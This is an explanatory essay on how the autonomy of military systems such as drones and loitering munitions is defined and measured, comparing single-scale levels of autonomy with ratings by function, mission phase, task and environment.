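# Measuring the autonomy of military systems by function and mission phase

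## What is being measured when a military system is called autonomous?

In military engineering, autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a stated function, within set bounds, without a person directing it at the time. A function is a kind of work the system does, such as navigating, searching an area, identifying a target or releasing a weapon. Some weapons already had this kind of autonomy in the Second World War. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the German Zaunkönig torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Systematic attempts to measure autonomy in military systems came decades later, as armed forces adopted uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats.

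Cognitive functions consist of perceiving, judging, planning or deciding, whether a person or a machine performs them. A task is one or more functions with a stated goal and conditions. For example, "search" is a function, while "find the lorries in this valley before dark" is a task. A mission phase is a period of a mission with its own goals and demands, such as launch, transit or return. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the system during the mission.

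A drone may fly itself, search with some help from software, and still need a person to release a weapon. How autonomous it is therefore depends on the function being measured.

### Unmanned, automatic, autonomous

A military platform is called unmanned when nobody is aboard, but the number of people aboard does not indicate how autonomous it is. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, distinguish the platform, which does the operational work, from the system, which also includes the crew, control station and communications links. The Predator, an American drone, is an unmanned platform within a heavily manned system. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a survey of US government plans, puts its crew at four operators for a single aircraft. Conversely, some crewed military aircraft have a collision-avoidance system that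 briefly takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

The word also has an older meaning in philosophy, where it refers to self-rule. An autonomous agent in that sense acts on principles of its own choosing; Kant's moral philosophy is the usual reference. Engineers require only that a machine determine how to reach a goal set by someone or something else. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a glossary from the US standards institute NIST, calls an unmanned system's operations autonomous when the system receives its mission from an operator or another system and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction".

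If autonomy means self-rule, one may conclude that no machine is autonomous, and Williams and Scharre note that some analysts hold this view. It is compatible with the engineering sense of the term. Problems arise when a richer sense is used in an argument about hardware. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that so strict a definition appears designed to let the ministry disown autonomous weapons, and that it differs from how most other people use the term.

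Many engineers also distinguish between automatic and autonomous machines. A 2011 Pentagon roadmap, quoted by Grabowski and Rajkowski, describes automatic systems as fully preprogrammed machines that can hold a speed or adjust the rudders to stay on a satellite-navigation track but cannot set the plan they follow. According to the roadmap, autonomous systems direct themselves towards a goal and can "determine what information is important". Williams and Scharre add a test based on output: an automatic machine always returns the same result for the same input and conditions, but an autonomous one may not.

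That test gives odd results. A crude decoy with a random-number generator in its steering would count as autonomous, while an elaborate image classifier that always gives the same label to the same picture would count as automatic. Williams and Scharre themselves call the distinction "almost irrelevant" to the question of how much human control is appropriate, though they think it necessary for understanding what autonomy is. For measurement, it is simpler to count a function as autonomous whenever the machine performs it undirected, by whatever mechanism, and to record separately how sophisticated the mechanism is. In a 2012 passage that Grabowski and Rajkowski reproduce, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly treated any "capability that is delegated to the machine" as autonomous.

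### Three meanings in one word

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, Scharre and Horowitz attribute much of the remaining confusion to the way people ordinarily use the word "autonomy". People apply it to at least three different things: the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's sophistication, and the type of decision or function the machine has taken over.

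The phrases about a "loop" describe the command relationship between a person and a machine. A person is *in the loop* when the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for human input before it continues. A person is *on the loop* when the machine can do the whole function alone but the person watches and can step in. When nobody can intervene, the person is *out of the loop*. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive weapons with an on-the-loop mode, such as the American ship-based Aegis system, which can engage incoming missiles faster than a crew could approve each shot. These labels are coarse. "On the loop" covers a supervisor who has ten minutes to think as well as one who, in such an engagement, may have no time to prevent a wrong shot and may only be able to stop the system from firing again.

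Sophistication is a separate dimension. People tend to use "automatic" for simple machines, such as toasters, trip wires and mines, that respond mechanically to one thing in their surroundings. "Automated" usually describes more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some speakers keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody could predict their behaviour directly from the code. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these degrees, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs.

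On the type of decision, Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both use very simple switches and leave the human out of the loop once somebody has set them, but the switches do different things. Scharre and Horowitz also point to the "autonomous car", which drives itself but has no autonomy in deciding where to go, because a passenger picks the destination.

Three familiar weapons show how far these meanings come apart.

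A landmine is at the far end of the command relationship, because no person takes part in the detonation, but at the bottom on sophistication, because it is about as simple as a weapon with a trigger can be. Writers therefore disagree about whether to call it autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz report that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out, because a mine is predictable, stays where it is and lies in a place known to the people who laid it. Lundgren and Wood reply, in effect, that landmines meet the most widely used definition, which is a weapon that can select and engage a target without further human intervention. Both sides agree on how a mine works but disagree about which property the word "autonomous" should describe.

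A cruise missile is far more sophisticated. Many types follow a programmed route, in some cases for several hours, by sensing the ground below with a radar altimeter and comparing it with a stored map. The missile navigates alone, but a human is in the loop for the choice of target, which is made before launch. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk also has a communications link that lets people redirect it in flight. Such a link changes the command relationship without necessarily changing how sophisticated the guidance is.

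Price and firepower are poor guides to a military system's autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft may carry excellent sensors and a satellite link, but in the generation that Scharre and Horowitz described, a person flew it and controlled every use of its weapons. Williams and Scharre's volume reports that in the mid-2010s, hobby drones costing under $1,000 had more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed military aircraft, because they could take off, land, fly a set route and follow a moving object without a pilot.

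The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home in on enemy radars, but they leave different decisions to the person who launches them. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a weapon of the Harpy's kind may need no better sensor or algorithm than an ordinary homing missile. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, which gives it about four and a half minutes in the air, so it is useful only if somebody fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area for any radar that fits its criteria. The person who launches it chooses only a region and a class of object, and the Harpy selects and attacks the specific radar.

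The three dimensions are conceptually independent, as Scharre and Horowitz say, but in practice an engineer cannot set each one at will. Software that must tell a tank from a bus through smoke, with nobody to check the answer, has to be more sophisticated than software that holds an altitude. Changing who decides therefore often requires changing how sophisticated the machine is, though not always, as in the case of the mine. Their analysis implies that anyone who calls a system autonomous should say which function they mean. Williams and Scharre go further and would replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". Caton, in a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, likewise proposes that policy should stop treating autonomy as a discrete property of a given system.

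### Who needs a measure

The Defense Science Board judged, in a report that Grabowski and Rajkowski cite, that attempts to define autonomy had been "a waste of both time and money". The criticism is fair for abstract definitions, but several groups have practical questions they cannot answer without some way of stating what a machine does alone.

Designers need to know which functions to build into the machine and which to leave to the crew. They and defence leaders also want to check whether a programme has met its goals for increasing autonomy. Williams and Scharre give this as a key reason for ranked "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full human control to full machine control. The working group behind Huang's glossary, which first met in July 2003, also chose to support a specific programme, the US Army's Future Combat Systems, because its engineers needed the same definitions.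 That programme was then the largest collection of robotic systems in the Department of Defense.

A vague claim of "more autonomy" can badly mislead buyers, who care about crews and costs. Grabowski and Rajkowski quote an estimate that about a third of the staff who supported US Air Force drones processed sensor data. An air force that pays for better autonomous flight may need fewer pilots, but it will still need all of those analysts.

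For testers, the bounds matter most. They can list and try the conditions when a machine has a fixed set of responses to well-known conditions, but they can test only a sample when it must cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning in the field, and so might alter its own program, almost certainly could not pass the testing required for military use.

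A commander has to know what a system will do when it loses contact with its operators. Williams and Scharre's volume sets out the options for an armed aircraft that has lost its communications link. The aircraft could return to base, continue reconnaissance, strike preapproved fixed targets, search for mobile ones, or fire back if attacked. Two aircraft with the same overall autonomy rating could differ on every one of these.

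Treaty negotiators have the hardest time because they must agree on words despite having different interests. The first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons took place in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Scharre wrote afterwards of "a strong sense of confusion" about what the participants were discussing. CNAS (2021) still found that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks, and cited scholars who wanted "function-based understandings of autonomy". Lundgren and Wood report that the convention's group of governmental experts has since agreed on a wording for lethal autonomous weapons, but they consider it far too broad. Choosing which functions such a definition should single out involves law and policy as much as engineering.

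### An example drone

A hypothetical armed reconnaissance drone flies to a distant area, looks for military vehicles, may attack one with a guided missile, and comes home. One operator at a ground station communicates with it by radio. In ordinary use, machine and operator divide the drone's five functions as follows.

| Function | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Keeping the aircraft stable at a set height and speed | The machine, with the operator on the loop |
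| Navigation | Following a route and making detours | The machine, inside a corridor that the operator has drawn, with the operator on the loop |
| Search | Pointing the camera and picking out objects worth a closer look | Both: software marks objects, and the operator can mark others or move the camera |
| Target identification | Judging what an object is | Software proposes a label; the operator, in the loop, accepts or rejects it |
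| Engagement | Aiming and releasing the missile | Software steadies the aim; only the operator can release |

The drone's mission has five phases: launch, transit, search, engagement and return. Search and engagement are also the names of functions. The search phase is the part of the mission in which the drone looks for vehicles over its assigned area, but the search function can also run during transit if the camera is on. The flight control function runs in every phase.

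If the radio link fails during transit, the drone can hold its height and keep to its corridor, so the failure has little effect on the mission. If the link fails during the engagement phase, the drone flies just as steadily, but nobody can accept a label or release the missile, so the attack cannot go ahead.

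## What do single scales of autonomy measure, and are they useful?

An engineer who places the example drone on a single scale of autonomy must find one level that fits both its flying, which it does itself, and its missile release, which only the operator can do. Engineers have drawn up many such scales since the 1970s. The scales rank different things, so "level 4" on one may have little to do with "level 4" on another.

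### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea teleoperators, machines that a person controls from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these machines, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, during searches and salvage work. No robot of the time could do a one-off salvage job alone, so the practical choice was how much computer help to give the operator. Their scale describes ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

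| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | (lowest level) |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | The person need not think of every option |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | The person receives a recommendation |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer makes the initial choice |
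| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer acts, but only with consent |
| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | The action goes ahead unless the person objects |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | The person cannot stop the action beforehand |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the person asks | The person must ask for a report |
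| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | The computer controls what the person learns |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer also decides whether to begin |

Suppose the example drone meets a storm during transit. At level 3, its software lists several detours and recommends one. At level 5, the drone flies the recommended detour once the operator accepts it, and at level 6, it flies the detour unless the operator objects in time. At level 7, the drone takes the detour and informs the operator afterward.

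The scale tracks different things at different levels. Between levels 1 and 4, the computer takes over more of the work of finding and choosing options. An inattentive operator blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same and only its reporting changes. The numbers therefore rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. For a missile release, moving from level 5 to 6 matters far more than moving from 8 to 9, which affects only what the operator is told after the shot.

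A later scale shows the mixture more plainly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a laboratory study by Endsley and Kaber, tested intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, because designers had usually given a whole task either to the person or to the machine. Its ten levels divide four roles between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At level 3, "batch processing", the person generates and selects the options and the computer implements the choice alone. At level 4, "shared control", the computer also helps to generate options, but the person does part of the implementation, so the higher level gives the computer less of that role.

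### The Air Force laboratory's chart

In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a scale for uncrewed aircraft in a paper called *Metrics, Schmetrics!* His Autonomous Control Levels run from 0, a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, a fully autonomous one. Each level has separate entries under "observe", "orient", "decide" and "act", the American fighter pilot John Boyd's four stages of decision-making in combat. Every second row of the chart is shown below in condensed form.

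| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: remotely piloted | Flight sensors and a nose camera | Sends data to the ground | Nothing on board | The remote pilot controls the aircraft |
| 2: changeable mission | Sensors for the aircraft's own condition | Detects its own faults | Runs stored or uploaded plans | Carries out an assigned plan |
| 4: adapts to faults and events | Data from friendly forces | Diagnoses most faults and compensates for them | Replans its own route when events require it | Carries out an assigned plan |
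| 6: cooperation among vehicles | Long-range sensors, plus outside data | Senses or estimates the enemy's location | Plans routes jointly with its group | The group reaches a tactical goal with little supervision |
| 8: battlespace cognizance | Infers the intent of others nearby | Infers enemy tactics | Plans with the group and chooses targets of opportunity | The group reaches a strategic goal with little supervision |
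| 10: fully autonomous | Aware of everything in the battlespace | Coordinates as necessary | Capable of total independence | Needs little guidance |

The columns in Clough's table improve on a bare list because they let an engineer record that an aircraft perceives at one level and decides at another. Clough also distinguished autonomy from intelligence. But each row has only one number, and the subject changes from faults and changes of plan in the low rows to cooperation with other aircraft in the middle rows and the enemy's intentions in the high rows.

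A lone aircraft cannot fully meet the description of any level from 5 to 9, however well it interprets its sensor data, because those levels require a group. Weapons such as the Harpy fly a programmed search and then pick out a particular radar to attack. The "decide" column would place the Harpy's flight plan near the bottom of the chart and its choice of target near the top.

Sheridan and Verplank's levels each describe an exchange between a person and a computer, while Clough's describe an aircraft and mention people mainly as a source of plans and supervision, so an aircraft at Clough's level 8 might or might not need a person's approval before it fires. NIST lists Clough among the contributors to ALFUS, the broader American framework that includes Huang's glossary.

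### Four steps for a ministry

Defence ministries have often preferred shorter scales. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Understanding how to scale and accelerate the adoption of RAS* sets out the four categories in the Australian Army's strategy for robotic and autonomous systems (RAS). An industrial advisory group to NATO proposed a different four-step scale in 2004, and the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems contained another.

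| Step | Australian Army | NATO industrial advisory group | Pentagon roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely operated | Remotely controlled | Human operated: a person makes all the decisions |
| 2 | Automatic: a person monitors and may intervene | Automated: the machine follows preprogrammed responses | Human delegated: the machine does functions that a person switches on and off |
| 3 | Autonomic: a person supervises the machine or gives it tasks | Autonomous without learning: the machine pursues goals by fixed rules | Human supervised: the machine can start actions within the tasks it has received |
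| 4 | Autonomous: a person starts the process and the machine can then act independently | Autonomous with learning: the machine can change its own rules, within limits | Fully autonomous: the machine turns human goals into tasks without further interaction |

The levels of the Australian and Pentagon scales depend mostly on what the operator does, while the upper levels of the NATO group's scale depend on how the software works. A machine that learns from experience but waits for approval before every action could therefore rank at the top of the NATO group's scale and near the bottom of the Pentagon's.

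People can disagree about where a system belongs even on a single scale. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, as able to select and engage targets independently by matching signatures to a database. In the next paragraph, it cites the same weapon as an example of the "remote-operated platforms" in use in Ukraine. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch, so neither description fits it well. The centre calls autonomy relative and says it is hard to tell whether a system is "fully" autonomous.

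The Australian scheme also uses "in the loop" differently from Scharre and Horowitz. It applies the term to a human who monitors an automatic system and may intervene, whom they would call "on the loop". Allies who read only the labels could misjudge when a machine will wait for human input.

Commercial drone makers had not settled on a common scale by 2024 either. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed another set of levels and asked the industry to agree on it. They acknowledged that people had been discussing the problem since about 2002 and that every new version had added "more straw to the pile".

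### What a scale is good for

A navy, a shipyard and a test range may each mean something different when they call a boat "semi-autonomous". If they agree to rate one particular decision on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the testers know what to test. At level 5, they check that the system does not act on the decision until a person approves. At level 6, they measure how long the person has to object and check whether the warning arrives in time.

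A single scale gives buyers a way to compare products. Two companies may describe their navigation software in different technical terms, but a buyer can ask whether each product proposes a detour, flies one after approval, or flies one unless somebody objects. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a page from a robotics teaching site, likens such classes to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. It adds that different regulations might apply at different levels, and that planners sometimes need to forecast what a system will be able to do.

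Levels are also convenient as procurement milestones. A contract can require level 3 for route planning at the first delivery and level 5 two years later, and an official who cannot read the code can still follow a demonstration of either. This is an advantage because the managers of a programme that aims only for "greater autonomy" can declare success at almost any point.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force and a co-author of the 1999 study, defended levels on different grounds in a 2018 paper, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. She treated the level as one of several design variables that an engineer can choose and change, rather than as a grade for the finished product. She also called for a model that covers more of the choices designers face.

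Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, arrange the choices from fully manual control through help with implementation, help with decisions and supervisory control to full automation. Endsley also asks which function the level applies to and when. The choice matters because of what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they must. If the amount of automation affects whether the drone's operator can take over in an emergency, designers need a way to state how much they have chosen.

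### The case for abandoning levels

A US Defense Science Board task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy, and the board concluded that the Pentagon should stop using such levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), calls the levels "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and, in some respects, counter-productive.

According to the Board, levels draw attention to the computer, although the military result depends on the computer and its operator together. Programme managers who plan by levels ask which functions the machine needs to reach the next level. They spend less effort on the displays and tools that let an operator confirm that the machine is following the mission's priorities, and the Board argues that nobody trusts a system without them. The resulting designs work in the expected conditions but fail abruptly outside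 them. The services then need extra people to fill the gaps, even though reducing staff is one of the main reasons for buying the machine.

The Board also objects that levels imply discrete steps of intelligence. It regards autonomy as a continuum, from human control of every decision to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. Levels also suggest that engineers can design a class of vehicles to operate at one level for an entire mission. But a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and machine. A system may therefore be in "more than one discrete level simultaneously", as the example drone is whenever it holds its own height while waiting for the operator to accept a label.

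The Board argues that Sheridan's early work supplied a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission, but that later planners used popularised versions of it as a development roadmap. They took these to mean that autonomy is the delegation of a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are separate stages of increasing difficulty. On that reading, a service that has built a level 4 vehicle should next build a level 5 one, whether or not any mission needs it.

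Sheridan later said much the same, stating in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

The Board also worried that presenting autonomy as a series of levels, with "fully autonomous" at the top, could lead commanders to imagine unsupervised machines and resist even modest automation. It insisted that people supervise every system to some degree and that no fully autonomous systems exist, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". It recommended that the department replace levels with a framework covering the division of cognitive functions, the phases of a mission and the trade-offs in a design.

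### Faults in the scales and faults in their use

The complaint that single scales neglect the operator is fair about Clough's chart but much less so about Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which separates its levels by whether the person approves the machine's actions, can object to them or is told about them. The Australian Army's categories also refer to the person, though vaguely. The fault is therefore limited to particular scales, and better wording could fix it.

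Users of any ranked scale are tempted to treat a higher number as an improvement, even if the scale was not meant that way. The preface to Williams and Scharre's NATO volume reports one chapter's finding that high levels of autonomy are "not necessarily desirable" for many tasks, and that the best solutions combine human and autonomous control. A US Air Force study listed some of the drawbacks: operators lose awareness of the situation, and decision aids can slow decisions, often without making them more accurate. An air force that rewarded its contractors for each level gained could therefore pay for a drone that its operators handle less well.

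Dividing a continuum into discrete steps is harmless if the divisions are useful, and the division between needing approval and allowing a veto is very useful. The objection about "intelligence" applies to the upper half of Clough's chart, where the aircraft must infer what the enemy intends, but hardly at all to a scale that ranks consent and reporting. The Board's continuum still runs along a single line, while autonomy involves several quantities that can move in opposite directions, as the step from batch processing to shared control in the 1999 scale shows. When one machine does more of the planning and another more of the acting, any single scale that ranks one above the other relies on an assumption, usually unstated, that planning or acting counts for more.

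Engineers can assign a level of autonomy to each function instead of one level to a whole mission. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a test bed for controlling several drones, in which the designers defined separate levels for four of the operator's tasks: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. Similarly, the example drone can be at level 6 for detours and level 5 for target labels, and engineers can set both levels again for another phase of the mission. The Board's objection rules out a single number for the whole drone, but it does not apply to a level for one stated function and phase.

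The Board's complaint about roadmaps is, almost by definition, about misuse of the scale. The Board also argues that descriptions of levels cannot serve as milestones at all, which seems too strong. "The operator can cancel any detour up to 20 seconds before the drone turns" is a good milestone, and it is a level 6 description with a number added. "A level 6 drone" is a bad one because a contractor could meet it by automating whichever function is easiest.

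The Board's list omits some difficulties. An article in eVTOL News argues that where supervision is possible, the user chooses in real time whether to supervise, "regardless of the designers' plans or prowess". The example drone might be designed to give its operator 30 seconds to veto a detour, which is level 6. If the operator is busy with another aircraft and misses the warning, the drone behaves as it would at level 7. A rating of the equipment therefore depends on an assumption about the people using it, which testers should write down.

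Researchers also dispute whether levels of automation (LOAs) help designers predict anything. The journal issue that carried Endsley's defence opened with a review by David Kaber. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he listed several conceptual criticisms, including that "some LOAs should not be used". In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that his criticism could go further. They doubt that existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they ask why their field remains attached to a model of "questionable predictive value".

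Endsley treats levels of autonomy as a design variable, which is of little use to a designer unless the levels affect operators in fairly regular ways. Experiments have to establish whether they do. A scale that fails this test could still help a buyer who only wants to know whether a machine will wait for approval, because it can describe the machine accurately without predicting how well people will perform.

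The Board's practical claims also deserve some caution. It says that roadmaps based on levels led to brittle designs and extra staff. It bases this on its members' close view of the programmes concerned, and does not compare them with programmes that did not use levels. It also blames hurried deployment, poor design and a procurement system built around hardware for many of the same problems, so it is unclear how much levels contributed.

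### Did the Pentagon follow the advice?

The Pentagon's research planners took up the recommendation fairly quickly. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the department's coordinating group for autonomy research, opens with the Board's definition and three-part framework. It sorts the work into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. It does not include a scale of autonomy levels. The department's science and technology budget for autonomy that year was $149 million.

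The briefing still used the word "level", but with a different meaning. Bornstein wanted the person and machine together to be able to adjust "the level of authority and decision-making" to the situation and to how well each was performing. This level describes the pair and can change during a mission, which is close to what the Board had asked for.

An early slide states that neither the fighter nor the machine is truly autonomous. But the later test plans still follow, in outline, a single scale of autonomy without numbered levels. They put "semi-autonomous" hardware in the middle term and the test of a "fully autonomous system" in the far term.

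The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) also organised its forecast by capability, using four categories (sense, think/decide, act and team). Under each, it lists what was available at the time, what was likely soon and what might come in the long term. Under "act", for example, route-finding was available, obstacle avoidance was likely in the near term, and navigation in crowded, changing surroundings might take longer. A planner can use such a table without giving any vehicle an overall rank. But most of the entries describe what machines can do, and the human partner appears mainly under "team", so dropping the levels did not by itself shift attention to how humans and machines work together.

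The Board had wanted the department to stop debating definitions, but its own definition changed between 2012 and 2016. In 2012 it counted any capability delegated to a machine as autonomous. In its 2016 study, it required an autonomous system to compose and select its own courses of action, and excluded systems that follow prescriptive rules with no room for deviation. The example drone's height-keeping is autonomous under the 2012 definition but probably not under the 2016 one.

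In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which it revised in 2023. The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by a numbered scale. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself can therefore still carry a semi-autonomous weapon.

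## Is autonomy meaningful only relative to a task?

The Pentagon's directive in effect rates a weapon's autonomy at one task, attacking targets. Many engineers think every rating of autonomy must specify a task, because "autonomous" means little without one.

People who call autonomy relative may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a rating must name a task, so "this drone is highly autonomous" is incomplete. A stronger claim is that the rating must also name an environment. The strongest is that machines have no general capacity for autonomy, so once an engineer has listed what a machine can do alone, and where, nothing remains to measure. These claims need separate arguments, because an engineer could always name the task and environment and still suspect that some machines are more autonomous than others in general.

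### A rating must name a task

According to the Defense Science Board, engineers originally used the word "autonomy" for the fly-ball governor of a steam engine, a pair of weights spun by the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, they dropped and opened the valve again. A governor could control an engine's speed for hours without human help, but it could not stoke the boiler, so any sensible description of its autonomy has to mention speed.

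*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals, G, under a set of uncertainties, U, if it can achieve every goal in G in the presence of every uncertainty in U, without outside intervention. The uncertainties are whatever affects the goals and is not fully known in advance. For a car's cruise control, they include hills, gusts of wind and the age of the engine. A goal may itself contain a probability, such as a 95% chance of staying stable, so the definition does not require perfection. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which is too vague to use until somebody states what to minimise.

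Because the machine must achieve every goal in G, whether it counts as autonomous depends on who chooses those goals. Over open sea, the example drone qualifies if its only goal is to follow a route, but not if it must also identify the ships below, because the operator has to accept each label. A manufacturer could make almost any product qualify by listing few goals, so a buyer has good reason to ask to see the list.

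Even for one task, a single rating may not be enough. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, divide autonomy into two parts that ordinary speech does not distinguish. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French call a person who can live alone *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA let them do less alone than they were able to. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

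Ability and permission both vary with the task. The example drone is able and permitted to navigate alone. In target identification, its software might label lorries correctly nine times in ten, but the drone has no permission to act on a label. If its commander withdrew the permission to navigate, the drone would become less self-directed even though its technical ability had not changed.

Some researchers prefer to define autonomy in absolute terms. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Michael Luck and his co-authors, who define an autonomous machine as one that generates its own goals. Under this definition, a machine is either autonomous or not, whatever its task. Bradshaw and colleagues connect this view with self-sufficiency, although choosing one's own goals seems closer to self-direction. The definition is coherent but of little use for comparing weapons whose goals all come from people,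 because the example drone, the Harpy and a landmine would all score zero.

### It must also name an environment

Asking separately for the environment is useful because people often leave out a task's conditions, even though a full statement of the task would include them. For example, a brochure may list "autonomous navigation" without specifying where the system can navigate autonomously.

Suppose the example drone has to follow a 20-minute route over open sea. Its receiver uses signals from several navigation satellites to work out the drone's position to within a few metres. The software steers the drone back whenever it drifts off course, so the operator can leave it alone.

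The same drone then has to follow a 20-minute route between the buildings of a city where an enemy is jamming satellite signals. These signals are so faint near the ground that a fairly weak transmitter can drown them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The drone falls back on its motion sensors and estimates its position by adding up its accelerations and turns, but small errors accumulate. Once the estimate is 50 metres off, a drone in a street 30 metres wide may hit a wall, so the operator has to intervene.

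The machine still has the same sensors, software and permissions, and its goal is still to follow a route, but it can no longer do so alone. Its self-sufficiency has fallen while its self-directedness is as high as before, a combination that Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust.

The drone fails because jamming and the city are combined. Over open sea, an error of 50 metres would leave it in empty air, so it could probably finish a short route under jamming. It could also navigate a city with good satellite reception. A tester might therefore certify, correctly for the conditions tested, that the drone can navigate by itself in cities and under jamming. A commander who took this to mean that it could navigate a city under jamming would lose the aircraft.

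Antsaklis makes a similar comparison between an airport train and a car in city traffic, which both have the goal of carrying passengers from one place to another. The train runs on fixed rails that nobody is likely to cross, so its main uncertainty is how passengers get on and off. The car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. Antsaklis says that, for a fixed set of goals, a system has more autonomy if it can handle a larger set of uncertainties. A cruise control that uses a camera to anticipate a steep hill has more autonomy than one that fails on the slope, although both are meant to hold the same speed.

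Bradshaw and colleagues use a thermostat to show how easily people overlook the environment. At home, it is self-sufficient and self-directed at its limited job, but it wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. In their view, almost any simple machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are narrow enough, and no machine or person performs competently in every task and setting.

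This matters to military buyers when they judge a system by its record. The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that most American experience with unmanned systems came from places where the enemy could not contest the air, and it listed jamming among the vulnerabilities that needed more attention. A good record in such a campaign is much stronger evidence of how a system will perform in similar campaigns than in a war against an enemy with jammers.

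Antsaklis argues that a specification need not describe an environment completely, because only the uncertainties that bear on the goal matter. The designer of an autopilot, for example, can ignore the layout of the passenger cabin unless it alters the aircraft's weight. This keeps the list of relevant uncertainties finite, but engineers may not know what belongs on it. A team that has never flown against a jammer could easily leave out jamming. A rating should therefore state the conditions that the testers tried, and readers should treat the system's autonomy under any other conditions as unknown.

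### Is there anything general behind the ratings?

Williams's chapter in Williams and Scharre's NATO volume offers the clearest support for the claim that there is no general capacity for autonomy at all. Williams argues that autonomy, unlike colour, mass or temperature, is "a relational property" that can be properly defined only in a particular context. He proposes a definition based on completing a task without human intervention. Under this definition, mission complexity, the operating environment, design trade-offs and legal or policy limits determine which functions are autonomous and how far an operator can control them.

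Bradshaw and colleagues likewise reject the idea that autonomy is a "widget", a component that can be installed. They treat it as an idealised description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact. If they are right, examining the drone alone cannot show how autonomous it is.

These arguments establish that autonomy can be observed only in a context, but it could still depend on a stable property of the system. A person's weight also depends on context. It is about six times greater on Earth than on the Moon, yet physicists explain both weights by the same mass. The drone might similarly have one underlying capacity that makes it navigate well over the sea and badly in the jammed city.

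The Defense Science Board says that the usefulness of an autonomous capability depends on the mission, the operating environment, the users and the vehicle, and that "there is no value without context". That seems right, but value is different from quantity. An electrician can measure a generator's output even if the generator is worth nothing to a household that never loses mains power.

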